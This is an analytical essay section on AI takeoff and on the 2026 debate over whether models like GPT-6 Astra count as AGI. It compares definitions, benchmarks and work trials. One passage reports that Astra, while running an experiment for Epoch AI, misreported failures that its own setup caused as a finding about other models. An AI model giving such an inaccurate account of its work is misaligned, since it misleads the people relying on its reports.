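For medicine or new materials, this is a strong argument against a takeoff in days. The ceiling of nine is less convincing, because it depends on giving the ordinary researcher a *β* of 0.1. With a *β* of 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. The model also treats the length of a test as fixed, but better researchers often make progress by finding a quicker test or one that settles several questions at once. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work.

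AI research is harder to speed up than pure computation but easier than laboratory work. Some of its experiments take two minutes and others take four months, so a takeoff in hours or days looks very unlikely while the long ones remain necessary. A takeoff over a year or two is much harder to rule out. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

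## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Takeoff starts when AI reaches roughly human level. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI had reached that level while he was presenting GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI trained the model on, said the same that month.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Asked at a briefing on 3 September whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman replied, "I think it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether the model qualified, but added "I think we're there". He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President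 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, saying that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 chips were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had an obvious interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot (2026).

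The AGI Society points out that neither man named a test or a score that would count as AGI. Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but that description doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks. He also celebrated Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already tried to define AGI more precisely. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates a system by its performance and the range of tasks it can do. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

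| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The word "skilled" makes this definition stricter than a comparison with the median person. A model's English writing, for example, has to match that of people who are fluent in English. How the system achieves its results doesn't matter, so speed and memory count whenever they improve the work. The first known definition of AGI, in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, instead required machines to rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed".

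Other definitions of AGI fall at widely separated levels. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to the Exceptional level and place the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI three levels lower, at Emerging. They think Competent is closest to what most people have meant by the term.

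It is hard to say whether Astra is Competent, because Morris and colleagues didn't choose a set of tasks or a pass mark. For example, if the scores of the invented System B from the first section are relative to the median skilled adult, it matches that adult on three tasks out of five. That makes it Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine-tenths. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, though probably not 100%.

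### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to ten points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

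The ten-point limit means a great strength can't make up for a weakness. A model that works a thousand times faster than a person gets the same score for speed as one that works as fast as a person. A system that scored 100 could therefore be far above people in most of the ten abilities, as System C is.

A total score can still hide uneven abilities. Scores of 90% and 10% on two abilities average 50%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 30%. A reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions a method that penalises unevenness and lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

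Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and would presumably score higher, especially at reasoning about new problems. Its score for long-term memory would depend on whether saved notes count. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system remembers through its weights or through notes is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard very large context windows as a workaround that hides a missing ability.

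### Old tests and new definitions

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed since 1950. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For this test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. Morris and colleagues say that modern language models pass some versions of it, but that it often shows how easy people are to fool. Nobody has directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

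The available results vary widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to check it. A company's models might together have all the abilities of AGI without any one of them being an AGI.

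Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten tasks for AI, and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester's own definition, published in August 2025, requires an AI to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools, and Forrester declared that AGI was here by that standard. But the first of its four stages only requires an AI to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a weak requirement for something called general.

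An even older model would qualify under a standard based on breadth alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts this with the view of another researcher, Joscha Bach, that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Bach expects such a system to learn better than people do from far less text, so training a model on more text would not bring it closer to his standard.

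### Real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research, drafting short articles and designing graphics, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

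The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis.

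In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including newer versions of both leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were about level on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Hong reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so here too the verdict depends on whether the models are compared with an employee or a contractor.

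The result "none on any task" is not as bad as it sounds, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the models will always fail the tasks that remain. The removal is also an example of a threshold effect. When a model's score on a task rises from 65% to 95%, somebody still has to check and correct its work, and AI takes over the task only when the last faults disappear.

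The Remote Labor Index measures something similar for freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web design. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. Many of the projects are visual, so the index probably understates what AI can do in jobs that mostly involve text. Still, an AI that succeeds on 15.8% of these projects is far from able to do most economically valuable work.

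### Easy questions and pictures

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In November Google researchers published a test of roughly this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four closely related versions.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, on repeated tries at all four versions of a question, they averaged 86%. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all four versions right twice in a row 78% of the time. The models' 86% is higher, which suggests that their errors are concentrated in particular questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra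 reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The researchers had built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the models would presumably do better on easy questions chosen at random.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap with puzzles that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of 85 puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Being able to read several books in seconds evidently doesn't help a model with this kind of task. These models are older than Astra and three people are a small sample, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large difference in scores.

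### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The definition excludes most actual jobs, because they also involve other people or physical work. By this definition, he called the model "almost" AGI.

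One of his tests was to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published scholarship. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to find and describe it first.

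Much of the benefit here came from speed. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel similarly told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. As with other partly automated work, the work people still do limits the gain. If Mollick hadn't looked at the website, the course would have been finished very quickly, but it would have been dull.

Mollick also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment salespeople. Mollick judged the plan to be as good as the work of a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business. His trials are therefore better evidence of what the model can produce under expert supervision than of whether it can work unsupervised.

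Mollick had already used the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The models kept the label over the next 19 months, though they improved enormously. In 2025 he mostly meant that they were unreliable. By November 2026 he thought the gaps were in taste and judgement rather than simple errors. METR's judgement tasks support this view, but the results on pictures suggest that models still make simple errors.

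### Can the crossing be dated?

| Standard | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of tasks, including ones outside its training | Reached by 2023 |
| Forrester, first stage | Learning, collaboration and tool-building, under supervision | Reached in September 2026 |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent | Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Undecided without agreed tasks |
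| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Mollick | Most experts' level at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Probably not reached |

The dates given for AGI's arrival range from 2023 to some time after 2026. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about what intelligence is, which no test result would settle. But if AI had gone from far below people to far above them in a single step, most of these standards would have been met within months of one another. The spread is therefore some evidence against a single step, though the remaining standards could still be met soon.

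Some people conclude that the term is useless. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Brockman's briefing, and had said his colleagues talked more about a "continuous ramp". Walsh agreed with the description but thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that without a stable definition nobody can judge whether Astra qualifies. Her objection is a good one against Huang's announcement, but it is weaker against a definition with stated tasks and scores, which can at least show which abilities are missing.

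Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date of AGI's arrival would matter little even if everybody agreed on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades in many fields. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as the possibility that AGI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

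The evidence on adoption is mixed. Brockman told Stratechery that a billion people used ChatGPT, which is very fast growth for a product launched in late 2022. But he doubted that people who use it like a search engine benefit directly from more intelligent models. The comparison with electricity fits these users better than it fits mathematics, where AI settled hundreds of open problems without anyone having to reorganise a workplace first.

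Genewein and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AGI may be better pictured as a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology than as one step. The changes could continue even if models stopped gaining new abilities, because existing abilities would become cheaper to use. They conservatively estimate that better hardware and methods cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to a quarter or less each year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Years after a model first did such work, a small firm could afford what only the largest companies can pay for now.
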